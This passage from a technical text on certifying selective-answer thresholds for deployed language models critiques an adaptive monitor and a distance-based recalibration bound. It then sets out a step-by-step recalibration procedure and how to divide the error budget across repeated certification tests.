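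Kotte promises to release the code on publication, which would show whether the experiments used the printed sign. Until then, both the 14 failures and the more favourable result on data split in its original order are poor evidence about adaptive thresholds. On that data, adaptation cut missed targets from 15 in 25 cases to 1.

Even the right sign would not have fixed the transfers. An update that counts abstentions as zero loss controls only joint risk, so half of the few released answers could still have been wrong. Updating only after answers would target selective risk, but a system that had stopped answering would then have no outcomes to update on and would never start again.

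Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives the outcome for every prompt, including those whose outputs it withholds. For each candidate threshold, the monitor keeps an upper bound on the average loss of all past prompts that scored above it, and it releases an output only when that bound is at most α. On the 16 transfers it certified nothing and withheld essentially every output, so it had no violations. It was of some use with easier tasks or looser targets. It released 65% of one model's data-extraction outputs at a 10% target with no errors, and 97% of the same model's name-marking outputs at a 40% target with an average loss of 0.26.

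The paper's proof covers only the average error over all past prompts above a threshold. This is weaker than control of the released outputs under arbitrary change, which is how the paper describes the result. If prompts turn bad just as the monitor begins to answer, everything it has released is wrong while that average is still low. Kotte argues that controlling the released outputs under arbitrary change is impossible with feedback on answers alone, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. But the same adversary defeats a system with full feedback, which also has to answer before it sees the outcome.

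### When to recalibrate

The certificate ends when there is a new model version, a change to the system prompt or template, a new or altered tool, or a new group of users, even if there is no evidence of harm. It also ends when the period in the population's definition ends. The insurer's certificate covers October to December, so it does not apply to traffic from January onward.

Between such events, an alarm from the random audit is the best trigger for recalibrating. A jump in scores or answer rate may have a harmless cause, so it should prompt a larger audit before any recalibration.

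Using the distance between old and new prompts to decide when to recalibrate seems to take less work. Rahman and colleagues use a bound that adds the total variation distance to the risk at calibration. Under this bound, recalibration is due once the distance equals the gap between the risk at calibration and the limit. With violations at 0.3% and a limit of 2%, that would be at a distance of 1.7 percentage points. In their noise experiment, however, the limit held until about 41 points.

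Chance alone would set off the stricter trigger, because two samples of 1,000 scores from the same population, sorted into 20 equally common ranges, typically differ by about 8 points. Waiting for 41 points would be unsafe, because that figure applies to one kind of noise in one detector. In the insurer's case, the right answer changed but the scores did not, so the measured distance would reflect only sampling noise. Rahman and colleagues say that the bound is useful only if the distance is known or tightly bounded. Recalibration, which needs labels from the new conditions, kept violations between 0.1% and 0.5% through all nine stages of their experiment.

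Once something has triggered a recalibration, the operator can work through it in this order:

1. **Move to a safe setting.** Before a planned change of model or template, keep the old version in service, since its certificate still applies if the traffic hasn't changed. After an audit alarm, send every answer to a person or withhold it. Raising the threshold is only a guess, because selective risk can rise as the threshold tightens.
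2. **Let the system keep answering out of sight.** It generates and scores answers without showing them, so that the operator can label prompts across the whole range of scores.
3. **Draw a fresh random sample.** The audited answers are a poor substitute. They contain nothing that the old threshold withheld, they may mix traffic from before and after the change, and the audit stopped at a moment when errors were unusually frequent.
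4. **Check feasibility on a separate part of the sample, then test once.** If some threshold can meet the target at a useful answer rate, run the certification test on the rest.
5. **Deploy the certified threshold and restart the audit.** If nothing passes, the safe setting stays in force.

Each certification test has its own chance of passing a bad threshold. An operator who recalibrates monthly at δ = 5% has up to a 46% chance of certifying at least one bad threshold in a year if the tests are independent. To keep that chance within 5% for the whole year, the operator can run each of the twelve tests at δ = 0.42%. The smallest error-free sample that can certify a 5% target then rises from 59 answers to 107, which adds little to the work of collecting a new sample.

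If the operator doesn't know how many recalibrations there will be, they can give the k-th test a share δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to at most δ however long the service runs. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and needs at least 72 error-free answers, and the twelfth gets 0.03% and needs at least 157.

A failed test also uses up its share of δ. An operator who draws a new sample after every failure, and counts only the test that finally passes, gives a bad threshold several chances to pass by luck. The record should therefore list every attempt, with its date, sample, target and share of δ. It should list the audit's false-alarm probability on a separate line, because a false alarm only uses up labels and withholds some answers, while a false certificate puts an unsafe threshold into service.
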